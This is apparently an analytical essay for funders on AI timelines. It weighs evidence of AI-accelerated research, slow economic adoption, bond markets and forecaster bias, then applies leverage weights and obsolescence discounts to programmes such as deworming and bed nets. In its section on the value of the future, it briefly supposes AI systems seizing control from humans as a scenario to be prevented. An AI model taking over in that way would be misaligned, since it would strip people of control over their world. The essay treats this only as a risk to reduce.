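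Anthropic's position has also changed. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In a public document in August 2026, the company said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version the company called it plausible that the speedup exceeded two. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold.

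On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about that too. So the August statement is out of date, but nobody has yet shown publicly that a doubling has lasted.

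A doubling in the pace of AI progress would mean that AI was multiplying researchers' work by much more than two. Cotra (2026) works through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities depend on both algorithms and computing power. Since growth in computing power didn't speed up, algorithms must have improved two to three times as fast as before. Better algorithms require researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have increased four- to ninefold. Cotra guesses that the increase was about tenfold, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold gain in October, though METR considers their answers very weak evidence.

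Even a gain that large might not create a self-sustaining loop. The test proposed by Cunningham and colleagues requires each extra point on a capabilities index to raise research effort by about 15%. Staff at Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain in April and a twelvefold one in October. If the company's models improved at roughly twice the usual pace, gaining 14 points in those six months, each point raised productivity by about 8%. That is about half the required increase, but it would be enough if algorithms are improving as fast as the highest estimate suggests.

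Lifland and colleagues read METR's findings as showing that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times by November. In August, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model had put the chance of this below 4%. Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods start from METR's report or from Anthropic's reports about its own work. An error in those reports would move many of the dates together.

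### Slow effects everywhere else

Much less has changed outside the AI companies. People used AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, and AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of US firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. AI may already be affecting young workers. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

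Productivity gains are also smaller when researchers measure them than when workers report them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) notes that a METR study found that AI made programmers 4–20% faster. METR thinks this estimate was too low, because programmers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part and risk having to work without it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would expect this pattern. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. Companies can invent quickly, but adoption depends on how fast organisations change their habits, rules and workflows. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work, not just replace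 the steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so they don't use "normal" to mean trivial.

They argue that the delay is longest where mistakes do the most harm. A widely used American program for predicting sepsis missed two-thirds of cases when researchers tested it in a hospital, and such failures give hospitals good reason to be careful with the next program. Tests of AI also tend to measure what is easy to measure. Passing the bar exam, for example, doesn't show that a model can do a lawyer's daily work. Some skills can only come from practice in the real world. Developers of driverless cars, for instance, have had to expand slowly enough to keep people safe.

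One reply is that AI might spread faster than earlier technologies because firms would have to change less to use it. A factory had to rebuild its floor to use electric motors, but a firm could give an AI worker a login and the same instructions as a new employee. New firms staffed mostly by AI could also take customers from old ones that refused to change. Revenue growth is some evidence of fast adoption. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But adoption could still be slow where work requires a licence, as in medicine, or where new firms can't easily compete with existing institutions, such as a ministry of health.

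Narayanan and Kapoor later agreed with members of the AI Futures Project, in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that AI would behave like a normal technology until someone builds strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. So slow adoption of today's models is weak evidence about how fast firms would adopt an AI that could do a whole job. It is stronger evidence against the view that today's models will transform the economy without further improvement.

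### Thorstad on the singularity

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improving AI will become more intelligent at an accelerating pace until it is far beyond any human. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that this is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and he doesn't think its defenders have provided it.

He gives several reasons to expect a slowdown instead. Research gets harder, and it now takes 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of computer chips as it did in the early 1970s. Weak links and the physical limits of chips and power supplies could also hold progress back. Exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in tasks such as playing chess and forecasting the weather, so AI might improve only steadily even if hardware improves rapidly.

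The usual answer to the point about harder research is that AI can supply more researchers, and Cotra's calculation already allows for the difficulty. METR saw no important bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in this finding and had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times, according to Infobae. Linear gains on a test can also be worth exponentially more money. The AI Futures Project finds that the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

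Thorstad's argument is still a good reason not to assume that a doubling at one company will lead straight to superintelligence. It is a weaker reason to rule out a transition, since the economy could also start growing rapidly without a self-sustaining loop in AI research. Someone who finds Thorstad convincing should mostly move probability from the next few years to later decades.

### What interest rates imply

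Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish look for investors' opinions in the bond market. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, they start from a standard relation:

real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth

Here γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. People who expect to be ten times richer in ten years have little reason to save now and good reason to borrow, and people who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. If many people held either belief, they would push interest rates up. The three economists first published this argument in January 2023, when long-term real rates were below 2%, and concluded that investors as a whole did not expect transformative AI soon.

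Suppose impatience is 1% a year, γ is 1, and growth is normally 2%, so the real interest rate is 3%. If investors were certain that growth would jump to 30% in five years, a ten-year bond would have to pay about 17% a year. If they gave the jump a 20% chance, the figure would be only about 4.6%. That rise of 1.6 percentage points is large, but heavy government borrowing could also cause one, and other forces could hide a rise caused by expected growth. Interest rates are therefore a good way to check whether investors are confident of a jump, but a much worse way to check whether they give it a 20% chance or none.

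Investors might also fail to see the jump coming, or expect the money to go to someone else. A worker who fears losing a job to AI, for example, will save more, which pushes interest rates down. The economists reply that if investors are missing the jump, anyone who foresees it can borrow cheaply now and make a fortune. However, that trade can lose money for years before other investors agree, and it is of little use to a trader who expects to die before it pays off.

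Later evidence gives little support to the view that the transition is near. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), found that long-term US interest rates tended to fall after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. In their simple model, this means investors had come to expect less growth or worry less about extreme outcomes. If investors had begun to expect an imminent boom, rates should have risen. But the releases in the study are now old, and investors in 2024 had not seen the evidence from Anthropic.

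### Past errors and the charge of bias

People have been predicting human-level AI too early for decades. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2025 and then by 2026, according to TechBullion. A commenter on *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* adds examples from outside AI, such as the mass famines that Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* and the fear in the 1980s and 1990s that tiny self-copying machines would turn the world into "grey goo". Clever people made all of these predictions, and their arguments sounded reasonable.

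Recent sceptics also have a poor record, at least on what AI can do. Todd scored forecasts from the last 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had solved 94% by September.

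AI researchers made an even larger error about original mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand of them, the median guess was that AI would take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one, though mathematicians have not yet formally validated the result.

But most of these forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now. So the record supports the sceptics on the economy and the believers on capability. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this, but so would many believers, who expect large economic effects only once AI can do whole jobs.

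The same commenter also argues that believers may enjoy the thought of living through the end of times, that the idea may appeal especially to people who like computers, and that believers may talk one another into it. In effective altruism, doubters may keep quiet because they could lose status or funding. Häberli, who wrote the post, replies that these points rest mostly on base rates and social dynamics, whereas many people who work on AI have changed their minds because of observable trends.

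Most of the forecasts that Todd scored were too late, the opposite of what we would expect if excitement were driving them. The exceptions came from the leaders of AI companies, who have the most to gain from optimism. Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen. People around METR were also too cautious. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose judgement the AI Futures Project partly relies on, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

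This doesn't show that believers are unbiased about the transition, because nobody can check their forecasts of it yet. Forecasters have to guess many of the numbers in their models, and the AI Futures Project admits that it may have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed its existing views. A planner should therefore give little weight to how many people in a movement believe something, since they influence one another. Test scores and revenue deserve more weight, because people see the same figures whether or not they are excited about AI.

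### An illustrative split

A planner can start combining the forecasts by estimating when AI will do nearly all desk work as well as an expert. In the table below, the fast forecast follows the AI Futures Project but allows for a deliberate slowdown, the middle one follows Metaculus, and the slow one follows the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. The forecasters did not publish these exact numbers, so much of the table is guesswork. "Never" includes anything after 2100.

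| When capable AI arrives | Before 2030 | 2030–2039 | 2040–2100 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast forecast | 75% | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| Middle forecast | 30% | 35% | 25% | 10% |
| Slow forecast | 5% | 20% | 55% | 20% |
| Average | 37% | 23% | 28% | 12% |

It is better to average forecasters' probabilities than their dates. Medians of 2028, 2033 and 2050 average to 2037, a year that none of the forecasters favours, and a planner who relied on it would overlook the large chance of a much earlier arrival.

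The transition could start later than the AI arrives, or never happen. Suppose that if the AI arrives before 2030, the transition has a 20% chance of starting before 2030, a 50% chance of starting in the 2030s, a 15% chance of starting later, and a 15% chance of never starting. If the AI arrives in the 2030s, the transition has a 50% chance of starting that decade, a 35% chance of starting later, and a 15% chance of never starting. If the AI arrives after the 2030s, the transition has an 85% chance of starting by 2100. Since the AI has a 37% chance of arriving before 2030, the chance that the transition starts before 2030 is 20% of 37%, or about 7%. The next table shows the full result and how it changes when the planner accepts one argument.

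| When the transition starts | Before 2030 | 2030–2039 | 2040–2100 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting split | 7% | 30% | 38% | 25% |
| The fast forecast is right | 15% | 45% | 21% | 19% |
| The fast forecast deserves no weight | 4% | 22% | 46% | 28% |
| AI's effects spread slowly | 0% | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| Bond investors are well informed | 3% | 10% | 52% | 35% |

The starting split puts the chance of a transition by 2100 at 75%. This is higher than the earlier 30–50% chance of explosive growth because AI could transform the economy even if growth stayed well below 30% a year.

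A planner who is convinced by METR's report might use the fast forecast alone. One who thinks believers are badly biased, or who agrees with Thorstad, might drop that forecast. Under the table's assumptions for slow spread, AI arriving before 2030 has only a 25% chance of leading to a transition in the 2030s, a 50% chance of leading to one later, and a 25% chance of never leading to one. For AI arriving in the 2030s, the chances are 5% for the same decade, 70% for later and 25% for never. For AI arriving after that, the chance of a transition by 2100 falls to 75%. The bond market row is based on the assumption that today's interest rates are four times as likely if no transition is coming before 2040 as if one is.

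A planner who fully accepts the fast forecast still gets only a 15% chance of a transition before 2030, because hospitals, factories and governments need time to change. The chance of a transition before 2040 ranges from 26% to 60% depending on which AI forecast the planner uses, but it falls to 10% if the planner accepts that AI's effects spread slowly. A foundation might therefore improve its estimate more by watching how quickly clinics and ministries in the countries where it works adopt AI than by following each new forecast of when AGI will arrive.

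A planner who accepts both the slow spread argument and the bond market argument shouldn't apply both reductions in full. Investors may be calm about AI because they expect its effects to spread slowly, in which case the bond market argument adds little that the planner hasn't already counted.

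## Choosing which arrival dates to plan for

Planning for the most likely date can be a mistake. In the health foundation's choice between mosquito nets and a vaccine, nets were better only if the early jump had a probability above about 60%. A foundation that puts the probability at 55% should therefore still fund the vaccine, even though the early date is more likely, because the vaccine would prevent so many more deaths if the jump came late.

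Leverage is how much good a given effort does if a particular scenario comes true, leaving aside how likely the scenario is. A scenario's weight in a decision is

weight = probability × leverage

An arrival date that is half as likely as another still deserves more of a planner's attention if effort would do more than twice as much good if AI arrived then. In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney observes that people have paid far more attention to how likely each date is than to how much good effort would do if that date were right.

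### Three dates for automated AI research

MacAskill and Mia Taylor tried to estimate leverage at different dates in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). They call it a rough research note and have limited confidence in its methods and conclusions. They compare three scenarios, in which AI becomes able to do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies is very probably the first to build AI that could cause rapid economic growth, and better software then improves AI very quickly. Few governments or industries outside software have adopted AI widely, and no binding international agreement covers it. Groups working on AI safety are fairly rich, thanks to investments in AI companies, but they probably can't spend most of the money well in time.

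In 2035 the United States probably still leads, perhaps with different companies, but China has a substantial chance of being ahead. By then governments and firms have had a decade to get used to AI. By 2045 the two countries are about equally likely to lead. MacAskill and Taylor expect that the later the arrival date, the more slowly AI will improve once it does its own research. Slower improvement would give institutions more time to react and to get help from human-level AI workers.

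Some projects suit only some of these dates. A programme that introduces school pupils to AI safety would achieve little by 2027, but by 2045 some of the pupils could be running laboratories. A candidate for a state legislature could reach national office by 2035 or 2045. Detailed plans that use existing techniques are most valuable if AI arrives in 2027. That date was almost two years away when MacAskill and Taylor published the note in January 2026, and it is now about one year away.

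### What the future is worth at each date

MacAskill and Taylor consider two ways to improve the long-term future. People can reduce the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control of the world from humans, or they can make the future better if no takeover happens, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup. The gains are

gain from preventing takeover = reduction in risk × value of the future without a takeover

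gain from improving the future = increase in its value × chance of avoiding a takeover

Suppose the chance of avoiding a takeover is 80%, and the future without one is worth 30 on a scale from 0 (a takeover) to 100 (the best achievable future). Reducing the risk by one percentage point raises the expected value by 0.3 points, and making the future without a takeover one point better raises it by 0.8. If that future were worth 60, the same reduction in risk would add 0.6. So people who work on preventing a takeover should care how well the world would handle everything else, which may depend on when AI arrives.

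To estimate the value of the future for each arrival date, MacAskill and Taylor assume that nearly all of that value lies in getting close to the best possible future, and that four kinds of failure would make this very unlikely. Fewer than 20 people might end up controlling almost all of the world's resources. A war or an engineered pandemic might cause extinction or lasting damage to civilisation. Too few of the people with power might have good enough values. Even people with good values might settle their views too early, fall for corrupting ideas, or fail to bargain with others who want different things.

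Taylor and MacAskill both guessed the chance of avoiding each failure, assuming no takeover and none of the failures above it in the table. Taylor's guess comes first in each cell, and the last row is the product of the four above it.

| Chance of avoiding | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| War, pandemics and other catastrophes | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
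| Too few powerful people with good values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| All four | 21% / 4.4% | 27% / 6.8% | 16% / 4.2% |

The two disagree widely about how good the future will be, but both rank the 2035 scenario highest. By their guesses, a future without a takeover is worth 30–50% more in that scenario than in the 2027 one. They put its advantage over the 2045 scenario at 55–90%. The 90% figure looks like an arithmetic slip, since they give Taylor's 2045 total as 14% but her guesses multiply to 16%, which would make the advantage about 75%.

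The 2035 scenario does well on concentration of power because the danger from a US lead falls over time while the danger from a Chinese lead rises. Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining an overwhelming strategic lead in the 2027 scenario, and a 22% chance of a coup if it does. That makes a 19% chance of disaster, which falls to about 6% in 2035 and 2% in 2045. If China gained such a lead, she thinks there is about a 50% chance that power would end up in very few hands. She puts the chance of a Chinese lead at 10%, 30% and 50% at the three dates, so this danger rises from 5% to 15% and then 25%. The later dates therefore look better to anyone who expects China to stay behind.

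The top two rows alone would make the 2035 future worth 4–6% more than the 2027 one. Most of the 30–50% comes from the rows about values and reflection. Taylor calls her numbers in those rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill was especially unsure about reflection. Someone who thinks a free and peaceful future has most of the value of the best possible one should see little difference between the dates.

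MacAskill and Taylor have doubts about their ranking too. They initially expected the longest timelines to look best, and they say that a slightly different model, or guesses made on a different day, could easily have put 2027 first. They consider the idea of including the value of the future more important than their numbers.

### When the ranking flips

If the numbers are right, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario is worth as much as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Imagine a team that could remove two points of risk in the 2027 scenario, where few others would have had time to help, but only one point in the 2035 scenario. The table compares the scenarios for a planner who gives them probabilities of 50% and 30%, and for another who gives them 10% and 40%. (Each scenario stands for a range of nearby dates, and both sets of probabilities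 are illustrative.)

| | 2027 scenario | 2035 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the team can remove | 2 points | 1 point |
| Relative value of each point | 1 | 1.3–1.5 |
| Leverage | 2 | 1.3–1.5 |
| Weight at 50% and 30% | 1.0 | 0.39–0.45 |
| Weight at 10% and 40% | 0.2 | 0.52–0.60 |

The planner who expects AI early should have the team prepare for 2027, and the planner who expects it later should have the team prepare for 2035. Preparing for 2027 becomes the better choice once the 2027 scenario is 65–75% as likely as the 2035 one.

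The team's effectiveness matters as much as the probabilities, and it changes as the date approaches. A team that could have removed two points in two years might remove only one in the year that remains. The 2027 scenario then has to be 1.3 to 1.5 times as likely as the 2035 one to deserve the team's effort. At 50% and 30%, it still is, but not by much. Since January, the evidence from Anthropic has made an early arrival more likely, while the time left to prepare for it has halved. A planner who accounts for only one of these changes could easily choose the wrong date.

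### Different advice for workers and funders

MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well pass the 30–50% test, and should focus on the shorter timelines. They advise funders to focus on longer timelines, because if AI arrives very soon, skilled people will be scarce, and it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before new groups could hire and train staff. For example, a funder's grants might remove only half a point of risk in the 2027 scenario but one point in the 2035 scenario. Even if the probabilities are 50% for 2027 and 30% for 2035, the funder should prefer 2035, since its weight is at least 0.39, compared with 0.25 for 2027.

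More time also helps funders build up resources. Effective altruism has grown by roughly 10–25% a year, and eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by between two and six. A slower takeoff might let funders use almost any number of AI systems as researchers, without having to find and train each one. MacAskill and Taylor accept that a movement can die out or lose its money or values in that time. Governments and other donors would probably spend more by then, leaving fewer great opportunities.

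MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend that people trying to improve the future, rather than prevent an AI takeover, plan for arrival dates around 2045. More safety research and a slower takeoff should make a takeover less likely by then, so improvements have a better chance of mattering. However, today's AI might be unusually safe because learning from human writing gives it a good understanding of human values, and later systems might learn in some other way. MacAskill and Taylor are also unsure whether improving the future will be easier later. People would understand the problems better, but those in AI safety know the staff of today's leading companies and would probably have less influence over a project run by a government, especially China's.

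The advice to funders is more convincing than the estimate behind it, because a foundation can check part of the advice itself. It knows how long its past grants took to produce results, and it can see that a three-year hiring plan is useless for an event one year away, whatever it believes about China in 2045.

### The case for preparing for early dates

Many people who work on AI risk think scenarios in which AI arrives soon deserve extra weight. In Coefficient Giving's *Timelines to what?*, Levin gives two of the reasons, drawing on Greenblatt. If AI arrives soon, few others will have worked on the problem, so each person's work counts for more. The work is also easier to target, because people can already name the likely companies, techniques and political leaders.

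Delaney adds that much of the danger may lie in the early scenarios even if they are unlikely. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving around 2028 and a 40% chance of arriving around 2036, and the risk of catastrophe is 30% in the early case and 5% in the late one. The early date then accounts for 6 percentage points of risk and the later one for only 2. But if an early arrival means near-certain disaster, extra effort there will change little, and it would be better to work on the later scenarios, where people still have a chance. The argument therefore favours early dates only for people who think early disasters are likely but avoidable.

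Another argument for planning for early dates is that a team that prepares for AI in 2027 can turn to longer-term problems if it doesn't arrive then, but a team that prepares for 2045 can't recover the lost time if AI arrives in 2027. MacAskill and Taylor agree that research communities built in a hurry could go on to other work. However, some long-term projects suffer if nobody starts them now. Delaney's examples are movements that grow year by year and international agreements that need many steps in sequence.

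Delaney lists other reasons to plan for later dates. Many people in AI safety are young and will have more influence in ten years, a future American government might be more willing to regulate AI, and a slower transition might leave more time to aim for the very best futures. He finds the reasons for acting on shorter timelines a bit stronger, and suggests focusing on the date by which AI has a 30% chance of arriving. That would be early 2029 by the odds Levin takes from Greenblatt, which are 25% by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031 for full automation of AI research. Delaney calls this rule very simplistic, and says people should in theory weigh the effects of their work at every date.

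Some work may be worth doing whatever the arrival date. The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models, argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that an intervention is probably too fragile if every small change in the forecasts affects it. That is a good reason to ignore small changes, but it is less useful for choosing between programmes like nets and a vaccine, where both are sound and the better one depends on the date.

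### Planning across a broad range

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident of a narrow range of dates. He forecasts AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, with a 10% chance of arrival within about three years and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century. Even Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AI early, had a broad forecast when Ord wrote. It implied a 28% chance of transformative AI in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. (The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates earlier.)

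A group that plans only for the next presidential term, because the transition is most likely to come then, would be unprepared for the 65% chance that it doesn't. By 2035, other AI companies might be in the lead, China might make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment might have made voters angry about AI. So Ord recommends being more open to policies that are impossible today and less willing to compromise on principles to please the current leaders of companies or governments. He also warns against public statements that will discredit a movement if the transition comes late.

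Ord thinks people working on AI risk undervalue projects that take five years or more. He once worried that a new book would come too late, since it would need about five years to have an effect. But he gives transformative AI only a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so he reckons that a book keeps 80% of its expected value. This is somewhat generous, because a transition in the sixth or seventh year would also cut short the book's influence. Still, a project that started out several times better than the alternatives can lose much of its value and remain the best option. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that AI arrives first. One example of a long-term project is Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to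 donate much of their income. It had more than 10,000 members 17 years later.

Research might lose even less value. Vladimir Nesov, in *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that AI systems could take over unfinished research, so starting a promising project is useful even if people have no time to complete it. That could hold for a theory or a set of experiments, but a half-built movement or clinic would be much harder to hand over.

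Ord partly agrees with the case for planning around early dates. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he agreed that work on early scenarios has special advantages, because it is more concrete and more neglected, and society is least prepared for those scenarios. He wants governments to do more of it, but he objects to telling everyone to work only on projects that produce results within a year or two. His median estimate was still 2038, though he gave the interview before METR reported on Anthropic's progress.

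### Dating the decisions

Levin thinks planners should ask when people will make the most important decisions about AI, rather than treat a forecast for AGI as a deadline after which nothing anyone does will matter. People have probably already made some of these decisions. They will make others shortly before or after dangerous systems appear, and others later still, when they decide how to use AI's capabilities.

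Levin gives the example of a person choosing whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make them 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036, after which it would make no difference. If transformative AI arrived at the end of 2033 and their work had no effect after that, seven years of work without the degree would achieve the same amount as five years with it.

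In place of that single date, Levin uses a rough split that Greenblatt endorsed in conversation. It assigns 15% of the total importance of all decisions to the years before 2029, 25% to 2029–2032, 20% to 2033–2036 and 40% to later years. The years after 2036 are the same either way, so the comparison leaves them out. Going straight to work scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60, and taking the degree scores slightly higher, at 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63.

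Levin then adjusts for leverage. He assumes that work does three times as much good in the scenarios before 2029 as in those from 2029 to 2036, and a third as much in those after 2036. The shares become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. With these shares, going straight to work scores 87 and taking the degree scores about 60, so the person should skip the degree.

Levin says the multiplier of three may be totally wrong, since he adapted it from a 2024 staff survey that asked a slightly different question. But going straight to work is the better choice even with a much smaller multiplier, as long as effort before 2029 is more than 1.2 times as effective as effort in the following eight years. That is easy to believe for someone who already has useful skills, but much harder for a new funder with no staff, whose leverage before 2029 could well be below one. The importance of each period is also a guess,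 and the 40% assigned to the years after 2036 is a reason not to ignore them.

Organisations outside AI can estimate when decisions will be made in the same way. A health foundation that wants poor countries to get medicines discovered by AI should ask when companies and governments will agree prices and patent rules. They might settle these several years before the medicines reach patients, or revise them many times afterwards. The foundation can't work out which is more likely from a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

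### Specialising by position

One person can rarely prepare for 2027, 2035 and 2045 at once. Delaney recommends that people specialise by position, even if they agree on how likely each date is. Delaney thinks staff at leading AI developers and people in key government jobs should concentrate on very short timelines, because they already have access to the people who will make the decisions, while school pupils should concentrate on longer ones, because they have little influence now and time to acquire it. Ord similarly wants a portfolio in which different people prepare for different dates.

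This works only if someone checks how effort is divided across all the groups. If every group chooses the near scenario because it seems neglected, it will stop being neglected. Delaney suggests finding out how much of the AI safety community's effort goes to preparing for each arrival date, which would show where another person could add most.

A large foundation spends enough to shift the balance between scenarios by itself, so it shouldn't put all its money into the one with the greatest weight. Its first grants for a scenario will probably do more good than its last. If each doubling of spending on a scenario produced about the same gain, the foundation would do best to divide its money in proportion to the weights. With weights of 0.2 for the 2027 scenario and 0.56 for the 2035 one, about a quarter would go to the first and three-quarters to the second. A small charity with a single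 team would do better to choose one date and leave the others to groups better placed to prepare for them.

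## Revaluing programmes whose benefits arrive late

Some programmes produce benefits over decades, so a planner can't match them to a single arrival date. A child treated for intestinal worms this year might earn more until the 2070s, and the transition could easily come before then. For these programmes, the planner has to estimate how likely each year's benefit is to still matter when it arrives.

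### The obsolescence discount

The obsolescence discount reduces a programme's later benefits for the chance that the transition has made them irrelevant by then. Its size depends on the hazard rate, h, the chance per year that this happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. If h stays constant, the chance that a benefit still matters after t years is exp(−ht), so

value today = benefit in year t × exp(−rt) × exp(−ht)

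where r is the ordinary discount rate. At a hazard rate of 10% a year, a benefit due in one year keeps 90% of its value, one due in ten years keeps 37%, and one due in thirty years keeps 5%. The same discount applies outside global health, for example to a food company's pledge to stop using eggs from caged hens by some future date.

Deworming is a good test case because nearly all of its estimated value comes late. Charities give children cheap pills that kill the worms, and the charity evaluator GiveWell expects the treated children to earn more as adults. Cohen explains in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay* that the main evidence is a single randomised trial in Kenya, which surveyed participants about 10, 15 and 20 years after treatment. The surveys suggest that treatment raised income by around 10%. GiveWell doubts that a perfect repeat of the trial would find nearly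 as large a gain, so it uses 1.4%. It assumes the gain starts eight years after treatment, when the child begins work, and lasts forty years.

GiveWell discounted later income by 4% a year when critics examined its method in 2022. At that rate, the gains from year 8 to year 48 are worth 14.5 times the annual gain. If the planner adds a 10% annual hazard, they are worth 2.3 times the annual gain, a loss of 84%. Benefits during the first two years lose only about 9% of their value.

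A hazard of 10% a year is high, because it means a 50% chance of obsolescence within seven years. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* (Delaney, 2022) showed how to get a hazard rate from a median date. Cotra's median for transformative AI was then 2040, 18 years away, which implies a constant hazard of 3.8% a year. A survey of 738 experts with a median of 2059 implied 1.9%. After allowing for risks that GiveWell had already counted, Delaney suggested total discount rates of 7% and 5% for the two forecasts, which would cut the value of deworming by about 45% and 19%. The same method gives a hazard of nearly 10% for the Metaculus median of 2033 for AGI, but only if deworming stops mattering on the day AGI arrives.

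Planners who add a separate hazard for AI also risk counting it twice. GiveWell's 4% discount rate already included 1.4 percentage points for the chance that a catastrophe, political upheaval or major economic change would wipe out the expected benefits. Planners should first subtract whatever part of that 1.4 points was meant for AI. Delaney assumed that most of it covered other risks, since GiveWell's description didn't mention AI.

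Bed nets lose much less of their value than deworming does, though they lose more than 9%. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) estimates that a net gives about two years of effective protection. But 25–40% of the modelled benefits come from higher income later in life, because children who avoid malaria may develop better. In Uganda, where this share is 32%, a 10% hazard would remove about a third of the total value of nets if the income gains arrived on the same schedule as those from deworming.

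In *SoGive review of GiveWell's discount rates*, Joshi (2022) tried a total discount rate of 10% in GiveWell's spreadsheet. One deworming charity fell from 13.5 times as cost-effective as cash transfers to 4.3 times, while the cost-effectiveness of the Against Malaria Foundation's nets fell by about 14%. When Kokotajlo asked GiveWell about its recommendations, it similarly replied that a 10% rate would make deworming look worse but probably wouldn't change its list of top charities, which save lives soon after it funds them. So a funder that already focuses on saving young children's lives has less to revise than one that focuses on raising incomes decades from now.

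The late benefits of deworming may also be smaller than GiveWell assumes, whatever happens with AI. The Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay* calculated from the Kenyan surveys that the gain shrinks by 12% a year, which would cut the total by 60%. GiveWell cut its estimate by only 10% in response, because the surveys were noisy and had measured income in different ways. If the gain does shrink by 12% a year, a 10% hazard removes 72% of the remaining value rather than 84%, because the last decades would already be worth little.

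### Uncertainty about the hazard

Nobody knows the right hazard rate, and choosing one in the middle would be a mistake. Suppose a planner thinks the hazard is equally likely to be 10% a year or zero. Deworming is then worth either 2.3 or 14.5 times the annual gain, for an average of 8.4. Using the average hazard of 5% would give only 5.3.

When the hazard rate is uncertain, the correct method is to average a benefit's chance of still mattering under each possible rate, rather than to average the rates themselves. If the annual hazard is equally likely to be 10% or zero, a benefit in year 30 has about a 52% chance of still mattering, which is the average of 5% and 100%. A steady 5% hazard would give only 22%, because nearly all the value of late benefits comes from the possibility that the hazard is low, and a single middling rate leaves that possibility out.

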